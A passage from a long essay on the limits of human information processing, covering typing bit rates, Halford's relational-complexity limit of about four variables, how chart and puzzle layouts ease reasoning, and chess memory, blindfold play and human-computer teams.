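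The main example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character provides only about one bit of new information, so the typist works at 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is random characters. How hard they strike each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) describes this rate as the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a person can remove each second.

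One might suspect that fingers are the bottleneck, but rates for activities that separate taking in information from acting on it are similar. Some of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected are:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
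| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figure for cards comes from a world record, set by someone who learned the order of a pack in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. "About 10" is a loose description, since the table's rates for reading and speaking are roughly three or four times as high. The rates also depend partly on how one counts, as Zheng and Meister elsewhere put a comfortable speed for listening to English at only 13 bits a second.

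Their critics mostly dispute what the figure covers. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. A person who trips and recovers, for example, uses a lot of information without thinking about it. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting these unconscious signals would give a vastly higher rate, although he found the case for conscious tasks convincing.

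Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They describe kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens had learned perfectly that most lines were near vertical, they would have gained only about two bits of information. This does not address the point about movement, but the dispute matters little for a clerk, because reading, calculating and writing are conscious tasks.

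A random three-digit number contains about 10 bits, so at Zheng and Meister's rate the clerk needs about a second to read one. If the quantities and prices all have three digits, a million transfers take nearly 12 days, and 30,000 take just over eight hours. A clerk who could hold both tables in mind would therefore finish in about 116 days instead of 128. In this example, the clerk's small working memory accounts for less than a tenth of the total time, and slow arithmetic for nearly all the rest.

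A calculator does each multiplication instantly, which removes most of the delay. Almost all the remaining time goes to moving numbers between the paper and the machine. If the clerk has to key in a quantity and a price every time, two million entries at one a second take about 23 days. If the tables are already in a spreadsheet, the clerk can avoid this copying by typing a short formula.

The size of a database raises the same difficulty. A terabyte of random data would take about 25,000 years to read at 10 bits a second, or about 6,000 at 40, so the owner of a drive that holds that much will never take in more than a tiny part of it. Searching reduces this handicap by letting a person find any single item quickly, though it doesn't give them an overview of all the items. For example, a person can find any name in an alphabetical list of a million with about 20 comparisons, by repeatedly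 halving the part that remains.

Elon Musk has said that brain implants from his company Neuralink should overcome the slowness of communicating with one's fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. They may be underestimating what an implant could do with unconscious signals. But if they are right about deliberate thought, better hardware would not remove the bandwidth limit that Yudkowsky raised against Chollet, because much of that limit is in the person.

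People also can't get around this limit by thinking about many things at once. Zheng and Meister point out that guests at a noisy party can follow one conversation but not all the ones they hear. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and he called the reason they can't "a deep mystery".

Chollet's claim about speed holds when a person can describe a task briefly, leave it to a machine and use a short answer. Typing "total the bills for each shop" takes a few seconds, and the machine may do a million multiplications moments later. The claim fails when a person has to take part in every step. Zheng and Meister note that organisers of tournaments in StarCraft, a fast computer game in which players command armies, let programs compete with people only after slowing the programs to a rate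 of actions that a human can sustain.

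## Charts that show several variables at once

Readers of a chart don't have to memorise anything, because they can look back at it at any time. If they still can't work out how its variables relate, the reason can't be a lack of storage. Charts therefore test the simultaneity objection more directly than notebooks or calculators do.

### How three factors interact

Suppose a bakery asks customers to rate its cakes out of ten. A cake can be fresh or frozen, carrot or chocolate, and iced or plain, which makes eight kinds. The average ratings, invented for this example, are:

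| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced carrot | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain carrot | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Plain chocolate | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Among iced cakes, customers prefer fresh to frozen by 5 points for carrot and 2 for chocolate, so the preference is 3 points stronger for carrot. Among plain cakes, they prefer fresh by 1 point for carrot and 4 for chocolate, so the preference is 3 points weaker for carrot. Icing therefore changes how flavour affects the preference for fresh cakes, which is a three-way interaction of size 3 − (−3) = 6.

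If the bakery's owner ignored the icing, the pattern would disappear. Chocolate cakes average 7.5 when fresh and 4.5 when frozen, while carrot cakes average 7 and 4. Both flavours score 3 points higher when fresh, so flavour seems to have no effect on the preference for fresh cakes.

*More On Factorial Designs*, a textbook chapter, warns that such patterns can quickly look very complicated when there are more than two factors. Three factors can interact in four ways, because there are three pairs and one group of three. Five factors can interact in 26 ways, and the largest interaction involves all five.

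### Interactions among four and five variables

In *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005), Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used interactions like these to look for the most variables a person can relate at once. They chose interactions because a reader has to consider all the variables together, which makes the problem hard to split into smaller ones. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting this kind of data.

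Each problem consisted of bar charts of fictitious data on an everyday topic, such as people's taste in cakes, and an incomplete description in words. Participants had to complete the description to match the charts. The description began with a simple difference, such as a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, and then said how this preference changed from chocolate cakes to carrot cakes. Each further variable added another change. Every variable had two values.

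A chart of an interaction among more variables has more bars and a longer description, so people might do worse simply because there is more to read. To rule this out, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions that had the same total number of bars and about as many words. They likewise compared a four-way interaction with two three-way ones.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. Their confidence also fell as the problems became more complex, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the experiment. After the harder problems, one participant said, "I kept losing information." Halford and his colleagues concluded that four related variables are about the most that people can process.

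University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), another press release, includes the comment "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The chart stayed in plain view, so participants could check the height of any bar they had forgotten. The information they lost was the relation they were building between the bars, which was nowhere on the page.

This result is the best evidence so far for Towell's objection to Chollet. Five variables were too many for the participants, even though they had a perfect external store and relevant training. Towell had assumed a limit of seven.

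### Relational complexity

The theory behind the experiment came from a paper published several years earlier, *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. In it, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue that the limit on thinking depends on how many variables people must relate at once, not only on how many items they hold in mind. A task's relational complexity is the number of interacting variables a person has to represent together in its hardest step, using the least demanding method people have.

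Halford, Wilson and Phillips use the choice of a restaurant as an example. If the choice depends only on how much money someone has, it relates two variables, money and restaurant. If the person also spends more on important occasions, but mainly when money is plentiful, there are three variables. If hunger also makes the person extravagant, though not when they are really poor, there are four. Halford, Wilson and Phillips think people can deal with about four variables in parallel. They call this a soft limit because studies give a range of values.

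Relational complexity doesn't depend on the number of steps. Counting a box of peas can take an hour, but the person deals with only one pea and one number at a time. A short sentence can be much more complex, as in their example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The reader has to work out who saw whom, who met whom and who slept before any part of the sentence makes sense. Having the sentence on the page doesn't make this much easier. Rewriting it as "the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept" helps a lot, but only someone who already understands the sentence can do that.

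Some relations look more complex than they are. Halford, Wilson and Phillips give a test for this, which works on a small set of facts:

| Fact | Person | Game | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | Tennis | School |
| 2 | John | Soccer | Park |
| 3 | Mark | Soccer | Park |

These facts involve three variables, but two simpler lists can replace them. One list shows who plays which game, and the other shows where each game takes place. Combining the lists recovers the original three facts, so a reader never has to relate more than two variables at once.

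If we add a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, the second list has to show soccer at both places. The combined lists then falsely imply that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts has lost information, so the reader has to consider person, game and place together. Similarly, tables that cover only two factors at a time do not contain the three-way interaction among the cakes.

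One of the two ways people can get around the limit is chunking, which means treating several related things as one item. Speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver reads it from a dial as a single quantity. A physics student can then define acceleration in terms of speed, and force in terms of acceleration, without relating more than four things at once. But people can't use the relations inside a chunk while they treat it as one item. To work out how the speed would change if the journey were longer and took less time, the driver has to think about distance and time separately again.

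The other way is to take the problem in steps, as people do in long addition. Halford, Wilson and Phillips call this segmentation. It requires a method, and inventing one usually requires understanding the structure of the problem first. Their reply to critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, discusses a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? If the days are numbered from Sunday as 1 and tomorrow is x, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so x is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday.

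Most people who remember school algebra can solve the equation in a few seconds, but the puzzle is maddening because turning the words into an equation is the hard part. Paper helps more with solving the equation than with finding it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips accept that people can learn methods from others that they could not have devised themselves, but they think such help is available for only a small share of the tasks people face. Chollet would presumably think the share is larger.

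People who can't chunk a problem or take it in steps may fall back on a simpler version of it, as the bakery owner would by ignoring the icing. Halford told the University of Queensland that workers who do this may make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure. The press release gives coordinating fire-fighting as an example of such work. A fire chief who considers the wind, the fuel and the position of the crews one at a time could miss a danger that arises only when all three combine.

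### Doubts about the limit

In a commentary published with the 1998 paper, Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle objected that the theory put too great a burden on working memory, and that people save effort by thinking serially. Their example was putting eight objects in order of size. By their reading of the theory, this requires relating eight variables at once, which should be impossible for an adult, let alone a seven-year-old.

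Halford, Wilson and Phillips reply that complexity depends on the hardest single step. Someone who already knows that A is larger than both B and C only has to compare B with C to put all three in order. The person can add the other objects in the same way, without relating more than three at a time. This answers the criticism, but it also supports Chollet's argument. Children can order eight objects, even though the task involves eight variables, because it can be broken into smaller steps.

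Juan Pascual-Leone, another psychologist, objected that chunking and segmentation were loopholes, because whenever somebody managed a task with seven variables, a defender of the theory could say that they had chunked some of them. Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied that they had given rules for chunking, and that researchers must establish how people do a task before calculating its complexity. The chart experiment is a better answer because the charts were unfamiliar, so participants had no ready-made chunks for them. If they had read five-way interactions easily, that would have counted against the theory.

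The theory is less clear about how to count variables. In 1998 Halford, Wilson and Phillips included the outcome, so a three-way interaction affecting how cakes are rated involved four variables: freshness, flavour, icing and the rating. They reported asking 30 experienced academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way, and the researchers took the most common answer as evidence for a limit of four variables. The 2005 experiment also gave a limit of four, but there a four-way interaction counted as four variables, where the 1998 method would count five. The two results therefore agree less closely than they appear to, though the difference hardly matters in a dispute about 500 variables.

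The wording of the problems may also have contributed to the failures. A description of a five-way interaction refers to a change in a change in a change in a change in a preference, which is confusing even without a chart. Asking people to predict the height of a missing bar would help separate trouble with the chart from trouble with the sentences. Researchers also seldom study interactions this large, so even people trained in statistics may have had little practice with them. The experiment therefore can't show what people could do after years of reading such charts.

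Later research has mostly dealt with the limit in general. In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) proposed that working memory and reasoning have related limits, on how many items a person can keep active and how many relationships between them. Cowan had earlier estimated the limit on items at about four chunks, so the paper connected two lines of research.

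*An fMRI study of relational complexity effects in a kanji pair list* compared brain scans of people recognising pairs of Japanese characters. Areas linked to working memory were more active when people had to process relations between characters, even though that condition had fewer different characters. The researchers concluded that capacity can't depend on the number of items alone. But brain activity is only an indirect sign of how hard people are working, and shows little about where their capacity ends.

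Even the figure of four is still disputed, though Towell's objection holds whether the limit is four or seven. *The Magical Mystery Four* estimates that young adults' central memory store holds three to five meaningful items. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Pascual-Leone argued that the figure would be closer to seven if Cowan also counted the mental operations people perform on the items. Cowan replied that rehearsal and grouping might have inflated this seven too.

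### Adding and subtracting 32 averages

Someone who can't take in a five-way interaction at a glance can still calculate it. Five factors with two values each give 32 averages, and the calculation needs only a running total. For the cakes, which have three factors, the owner adds the rating of the fresh, iced carrot cake. Every other cake differs from that one in one, two or three ways. The owner subtracts its rating if the number of differences is odd and adds it if the number is even. Going along the rows of the table gives:

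9 − 4 − 7 + 5 − 5 + 4 + 8 − 4 = 6

This matches the earlier answer. The method uses the same odd-or-even rule as the clerk's switches, and it works for any number of two-valued factors. Combining 32 averages takes 31 additions and subtractions, or about five minutes at ten seconds each.

The participants who did no better than chance could therefore probably have done much better with a pencil, this rule and some time. The sign of the result determines whether the last change in a description is an increase or a decrease, and they could have calculated the smaller changes in the same way. But they could not see the answer by looking at the chart and thinking.

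But the number may not mean much to the person who calculated it. Suppose the bakery also varies the size and price of its cakes, and the five-way interaction comes to 4. This means that price changes by 4 points the way that size changes the way that icing changes the way that flavour changes the preference for fresh cakes. That description is correct, but very few readers could use it.

According to Halford, Wilson and Phillips, someone has relational knowledge only if they can supply any part of a relation from the rest. A pupil who understands proportions, for example, can find whichever number is missing from 4/8 = 12/24. The owner who has only the number 4 lacks this knowledge and can't work out whether icing matters more for large cakes or small ones. That question and each one after it require another calculation from the table.

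The owner often doesn't need to grasp the whole interaction. To find the most popular cake, the owner can go down the 32 averages, comparing each with the highest so far. To learn how customers rate small, cheap, plain, frozen chocolate cakes, the owner can look up one entry. The limit matters more when the owner wants to know why customers answered as they did, or how they would rate a lemon cake that nobody has baked.

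Calculation can also lead to understanding. If the owner notices from the numbers that iced carrot cakes lose 5 points when frozen, the owner may taste one and discover that freezing makes the icing watery. "Watery icing" is a single idea that explains that row of the table, and it leaves room in working memory for the other cakes. The theory allows for this, since a person who finds a reason for a pattern can treat the pattern as a chunk. But a pattern may not have such a simple reason.

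Halford thinks the limit applies to space as well. He told the University of Queensland that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and could not understand a world with five. But mathematicians calculate distances in five dimensions by squaring the difference along each dimension, adding the squares and taking the square root. Few, if any, would claim to picture the result, but many would say they understand it. If they are right, people can understand something without holding all of it in mind at once.

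### From a number game to noughts and crosses

A tool can also rearrange a problem so that its user can see the answer without calculating it. In one simple game, for example, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be claimed only once. The first player to hold any three numbers that add up to 15 wins.

Suppose Ann takes 2 and Ben takes 3. Ann takes 6, so Ben has to take 7 to stop her making 2 + 6 + 7. Ben now has 3 and 7, so Ann has to take 5 to stop him making 15. To see whether Ann is winning, a player has to check each pair of her numbers. Her 2 and 6 make 15 only with 7, which Ben has. Her 2 and 5 make 15 with 8, which is free, and her 5 and 6 make 15 with 4, which is also free. Ben can take only one of 8 and 4, so Ann will win with the other. Most people would have to stop and think to work this out, even with all the numbers written down.

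The same position is much easier to read on a square:

| 2 (Ann) | 7 (Ben) | 6 (Ann) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 (Ann) | 1 |
| 4 | 3 (Ben) | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. So the number game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Ann has the centre and both top corners, and anyone who has played noughts and crosses can see, without adding anything, that she threatens to complete both diagonals.

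The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used this game in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) to show how much a problem's difficulty depends on its representation. He and Jill Larkin later developed the idea in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They called two representations informationally equivalent if people can work out from each everything that is in the other, and computationally equivalent if people can also draw the same conclusions from both with about the same ease. The list of numbers and the square are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

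Larkin and Simon compared written descriptions with diagrams for a pulley problem and a geometry problem. In a written description, facts that belong together may be several lines apart, and the reader has to match them by their labels. A diagram usually puts them side by side, so the reader spends less time searching and can recognise some of the answers by eye.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips apply their limit of about four variables to deliberate reasoning and exempt vision, which they say has a higher capacity but handles only particular kinds of input. Towell made much the same distinction when he described an older, parallel system beneath conscious thought. Someone who uses a chart to move a problem from reasoning to vision can therefore avoid the limit without raising it. But as Halford, Wilson and Phillips also say, people can't reprogram their vision by thinking, so the chart has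 to present the variables in a form that vision can already process.

A layout can also reduce how much people have to remember. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (1994), Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman tested versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves objects of different sizes between three places, one at a time. The player may move only the largest object in a place, and only to a place where it will again be the largest. In one version, the objects were oranges on plates, and players had to remember both rules. In another, they were stacked cups of coffee. Players could not pull a cup out from under another, and a small cup placed on a larger one would fall in and spill the coffee, so the cups themselves enforced both rules.

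The two puzzles had the same structure, but people found the cups much easier than the oranges. A version with doughnuts on pegs, which enforced only one of the two rules, was between them in difficulty. Players who don't have to remember a rule have more working memory left for planning, much as people learned a second list of words better after saving the first list.

### When no good layout exists

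A chart's layout can matter even when the relation it shows is simple. In *Gestalt laws of perceptual organisation and graph comprehension* (2012), undergraduates thought aloud while they interpreted graphs of just two factors with two values each. Those given line graphs were more likely to misread the data, or fail to interpret them at all, than those given bar charts of the same numbers. The researchers attributed this to how people visually group the parts of a picture, since a line joins some points and separates them from others. One of two redesigned line graphs produced a significant improvement.

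The format matters less to experts. Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, found that experienced users did equally well with both. Apparently, people who know what to look for can find it even in a poor layout, but beginners need a good one. Larkin and Simon put "sometimes" in their title for a similar reason, since a diagram helps only people who know how to use it.

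Somebody also has to find the layout. Players today can copy the square of numbers, which Chinese scholars knew about two thousand years ago. A player who had to invent it would first need the idea that the game might fit on a board. Working out where the numbers go is easier. The number 5 belongs to four of the winning trios, so it must go in the centre, which lies on four lines. Each even number belongs to three trios and must go in a corner, and the other odd numbers go along the sides. Paper makes it easy to follow up the idea, but the player still has to think of it, as with the lamp and its unknown switches.

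The board doesn't work for every game of this kind. If the winning total is 14 instead of 15, there are still eight winning trios, such as 1 + 4 + 9 and 3 + 5 + 6. But no number belongs to four of them, as the number in the centre square must, so the game can't be played as noughts and crosses. One could draw nine dots and join each trio with a line or a curve, but players would have to learn to read the new diagram, and they might prefer to do the sums.

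Surprisingly, a large interaction does have a layout that people can recognise at once. Someone first has to calculate and subtract all the simpler effects, such as the general preference for fresh cakes. For the eight cakes, only the three-way interaction then remains, and it raises or lowers each rating by 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. If neighbouring cells differ in only one factor, the signs alternate:

| | Iced carrot | Iced chocolate | Plain chocolate | Plain carrot |
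|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Frozen | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

This table looks like part of a chessboard if the positive cells are white and the negative ones black. A pure five-way interaction makes the same pattern in a table of four rows and eight columns. Engineers have used tables ordered this way since the 1950s to simplify electronic circuits.

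A reader who saw the chessboard would know immediately that all five factors interact, which participants in the 2005 experiment could not reliably tell from their bars. The reader would still be far from knowing why anyone likes a particular cake, and would be relying on whoever had removed the simpler effects and put the columns in the right order.

The method also runs out of space quickly, because each extra factor doubles the number of cells. Twenty factors need about a million cells, roughly one for every pixel on a small computer screen. Towell's 500 variables would need far more than any screen could show, even if each variable had only two values, and almost all of the cells would be empty because nobody could collect that much data.

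Anyone who wants to look at 500 variables therefore has to choose a few for each chart. Like searching the notebook in small groups, this would miss a joint pattern among more variables than one chart can show. Nobody knows a general way to find a layout that reveals such a pattern, or whether such a layout exists.

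## Chess with the board in view, without it, and with a computer

Both players in a chess game can see all they need to know about the position for as long as the clock allows, apart from a few details such as whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle. Yet one of them may find a winning move that the other would not find in an hour. Tournament organisers sometimes hide the board, shorten the thinking time or let players use a computer, so chess offers evidence about the effect of each change separately.

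### Five seconds with a position

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters considered better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. The difference between the groups was much clearer when he showed players an unfamiliar position for about five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. Masters put nearly all of the 25 or so pieces on the right squares.

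Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. They used positions from real games, and others in which they had moved the pieces to random squares. The average results for real positions from the middle of a game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, were:

| | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly after one look | 16 | 8 | 4 |
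| Pieces in the first chunk recalled | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Number of chunks recalled | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

With random positions, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real ones, and the master had no advantage. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small lead on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance. But the master's advantage with real positions depended on having seen similar ones before. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013), a review of a book on blindfold chess by Eliot Hearst and John Knott, reports that chess masters' general memory is no better than the average person's.

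Chase and Simon identified the chunks by timing the players as they put pieces on the board. Players placed a few pieces quickly, paused, and then placed a few more. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example by standing side by side or defending each other. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related only slightly more often than chance. Most of the master's chunks were stock patterns, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king behind its pawns.

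Chase and Simon had expected the larger chunks, but they had also expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks. They suggested that the master might group chunks into still larger units, or might work out from experience where the remaining pieces probably stood. De Groot had pointed out that someone who set up the most typical position from master games would get 44% of the pieces right.

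In another task, the players copied positions that stayed in view, looking back as often as they liked. In middle games the master and the beginner both placed about two pieces per glance. When they looked back, the master took an average of 2.8 seconds to place the next piece and the beginner took 3.5. From memory, the master had placed four times as many pieces as the beginner. An external store therefore made up for most of the difference between them in copying, as Chollet would predict, but being able to see every piece did not mean the beginner knew what to do with them.

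Three players are very few, though later experiments with more people confirmed that stronger players recall real positions better and in larger chunks.

### Long-term memory as extra working memory

Suppose a queen and rook are attacking a king that stands behind three pawns, with a knight nearby. A beginner has to think about seven pieces, while a master may see two items, a familiar attack and a familiar defence, and still have room in working memory to consider the other side of the board.

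This qualifies Towell's objection to Chollet, since the limit is on the number of chunks. A chess position can contain a true joint pattern, because moving one pawn by one square may ruin a winning attack. Masters often notice almost immediately when this happens, even with more than seven pieces involved.

But the random boards show how narrow this ability is. Towell's 500 variables are more like a random board than a real game. A book of ten thousand diagrams is little help during a game to someone who hasn't studied them.

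Ericsson and Kintsch went further than Chase and Simon in *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995), which sets out the theory that Rupert applied to long conversations. Chess was one of their main examples. Players who do another task for half a minute before setting up a position from memory forget very little of it, although the distraction should erase a position held only in short-term memory. Ericsson and Kintsch concluded that skilled players store the position in long-term memory within seconds and can retrieve it whenever they need it.

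The theory grew out of work on people who had trained themselves to remember digits. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon described one such student, who could at first repeat about seven digits. He was a keen runner and began to remember digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for a mile. After more than 200 hours of practice he could repeat about 80 digits, but still only about six letters.

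Chess players can do something similar. One master practised until he could reproduce up to nine positions seen one after another, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. If he had only seven places in short-term memory, each would have had to hold about 23 pieces, which is nearly a whole board.

Psychologists disagree about how players do this. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet favours the theory that the most common chunks develop into "templates", larger frameworks for familiar types of position. His computer model of a grandmaster has 150,000 chunks, and 62% of the moves it considers come from templates. The figures for real grandmasters may differ.

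### Playing blindfold

In blindfold chess, players hear or read their opponent's moves and must track the position in their heads. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) report in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* that some masters have played 30 to 45 such games at once. They also describe work by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, who found that masters could not recall positions reached by random, illegal moves, though a real board would hold those positions as well as any others. Campitelli and Gobet, in *The mind's eye in blindfold chess*, likewise attribute blindfold play to knowledge in players' long-term memory.

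An annual tournament in Monaco made it possible to measure how much worse grandmasters play when they cannot see the pieces. Each year, twelve grandmasters played one another in two rapid games, one with the pieces in view and one blindfold. In the blindfold games, players saw an empty board on a computer screen and got ten extra seconds per move to type it in.

Christopher Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used the tournaments from 1993 to 1998, which included 396 rapid games and 396 blindfold ones. They compared these with slow games between the same players. The players had an average of about three minutes per move in the slow games and less than 30 seconds in the others. A chess program then looked for blunders, which Chabris and Hearst defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. (Chess players measure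 an advantage in pawns, the weakest pieces, and 1.5 is usually enough to win.)

Jeremic and colleagues later analysed the same rapid and blindfold games with a stronger program, and added another 396 pairs of games from 2002 to 2007. The numbers of blunders per thousand moves were:

| Games and analysis | Slow | Rapid | Rapid blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
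| 1993–1998, Jeremic and colleagues | not analysed | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007, Jeremic and colleagues | not analysed | 5.84 | 8.42 |

In Chabris and Hearst's figures, grandmasters blundered 36% more often when they had five-sixths less time to think, and their blunders were larger by about half a pawn on average. Playing without sight of the board raised the blunder rate by a further 11%, which could easily be due to chance, and did not make the blunders reliably larger. On this evidence, grandmasters need thinking time much more than they need to see the board.

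The later analysis weakens that conclusion. When Jeremic and colleagues analyzed the same games with the stronger program, blindfold players made 1.81 more blunders per thousand moves than players who could see the board, almost exactly the increase from having less time in Chabris and Hearst's analysis (1.83). The difference was statistically significant when counted per move but not per game, partly because blindfold games were shorter. In the later tournaments it was larger and significant by both measures. Jeremic and colleagues left out slow games, so it is not known whether more time would still appear to help more than seeing the board if the same program were used to analyze all three kinds of game.

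Jeremic, a grandmaster, suspects that players became better at rapid chess after the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games in 2000. That would explain why the rate of blunders fell more in rapid games than in blindfold ones.

Gobet also objects that programs detect gross mistakes, but the best players more often lose through a series of small ones. He adds that a few players may have made most of the blunders, and that players who can't see the board may choose safer positions, which would make blindfold chess look easier than it is.

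Even by the less favourable count, grandmasters playing blindfold blundered on fewer than one move in a hundred. Most beginners would lose track of the pieces after a few moves. Seeing the board therefore helps players less the more chess they have learned, much as people with good short-term memories relied less on writing in the experiments with lists of letters.

### What more time is worth

Gobet also draws a different conclusion from the slow and rapid games, which is that grandmasters find most good moves by recognising patterns. If they relied mainly on calculating ahead, he argues, having a sixth of the time should have caused many more mistakes than it did. Gobet and Simon had made the same case in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), using matches in which Kasparov played several strong opponents at once. They put his strength in these matches only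 slightly below his normal level, although he had little time to look ahead, but his results varied a good deal from match to match.

The number of mistakes is weaker evidence for the importance of patterns than it seems, because the work of calculating grows quickly with each move ahead. If each further move triples the number of positions to check, a player with six times as long can see less than two moves further. A player who only calculated might therefore also lose little by playing faster. De Groot's finding that masters consider no more moves than weaker players is better evidence.

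Gobet accepts that players need both to recognise patterns and to look ahead, and he thinks they repeatedly recognise patterns, or chunks, in the positions they imagine. A player might think, "If I take the knight, the queen takes back, and then my rook is attacked." Each step involves only a few items, but the player can judge the resulting position as a whole only by recognising patterns in it.

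More time helps with the steps. It does much less for a beginner who cannot tell whether the final position is good.

### People and programs together

A chess program stores information, but it also processes it by calculating moves and evaluating positions. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), an essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov describes a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in which both players could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. The match with computers ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

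Kasparov also recounts a 2005 internet tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people with computers did better than even the strongest computers alone. Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, could not keep up with a strong player who had an ordinary laptop. But the winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov credits their skill at directing the programs to examine the right positions deeply, and concludes that a good way of working with computers can matter more than chess strength or computing power.

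This story comes from a single tournament, and luck may have played a part. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared results from many events and supports part of it. Players who did well with programs were not generally the ones who did well without them, and some of the evidence suggested that players who were better on their own did worse with programs.

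The people in these teams could contribute partly because programs had known weaknesses. In 2005 programs calculated very accurately but often misjudged slow plans whose benefits lay beyond the moves they had examined. Programs have since improved enormously, partly because they now use neural networks to evaluate positions. The best have ratings of about 3,600 on lists based on games between programs, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not exactly comparable, but if they were, Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against the best programs.

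In ordinary play, with minutes or hours for the whole game, a person can therefore add almost nothing to a leading program. The person can contribute to the choice of moves only by overruling the program, which requires knowing when it is wrong, and it is usually right. The students with the rigged calculator also had to detect a tool's mistakes, but a rough estimate would have been enough to do so.

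In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use chess programs. They can run several programs for hours, compare the results, and decide which lines to give more computing time. They may also recognise a "fortress", a position that one side can defend indefinitely, when a program evaluates it as winning for the other side.

These contributions are now hard to detect in the results. Hans Berliner, the master in Chase and Simon's experiments, won the world correspondence championship in the 1960s, when players had only boards, books, notes and plenty of time. He won 12 of his 16 games and drew the other four. By the early 2020s, more than nine out of ten games in the leading correspondence events ended in draws. If 95% of games are draws, a player can expect fewer than one win or loss in 16 games, so a real difference between two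 players may never show in their results.

This many games could be drawn even if the people contribute something, because most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and both sides may now be close to that standard. But if a program can already draw unaided, a skilled partner can improve its results very little. Berliner was far ahead of his rivals when players had only a board and more time, and programs have since made the players nearly equal.

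### The result and the understanding

A player who copies a program's moves gets its results, but whether the player also understands them depends partly on the position. A program typically displays a number, such as +1.3 for an advantage of 1.3 pawns, and the moves it calculates as best for both sides. If those moves lead to checkmate in three, an ordinary player can check every reply and see why the first move wins. But if the program ranks a quiet pawn move first because of what may happen 20 moves later, the reasons are spread over millions of positions, and the player can follow the displayed moves and still not know why another pawn move would have been worse.

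The player can explore further with the program, for instance by trying the other pawn move and seeing the program's reply. After trying enough moves, a strong player may recognise a general idea behind the replies, such as a weak square that both pawn moves affect. But the player has to choose the moves and recognise the idea, and a beginner may not know which moves to try.

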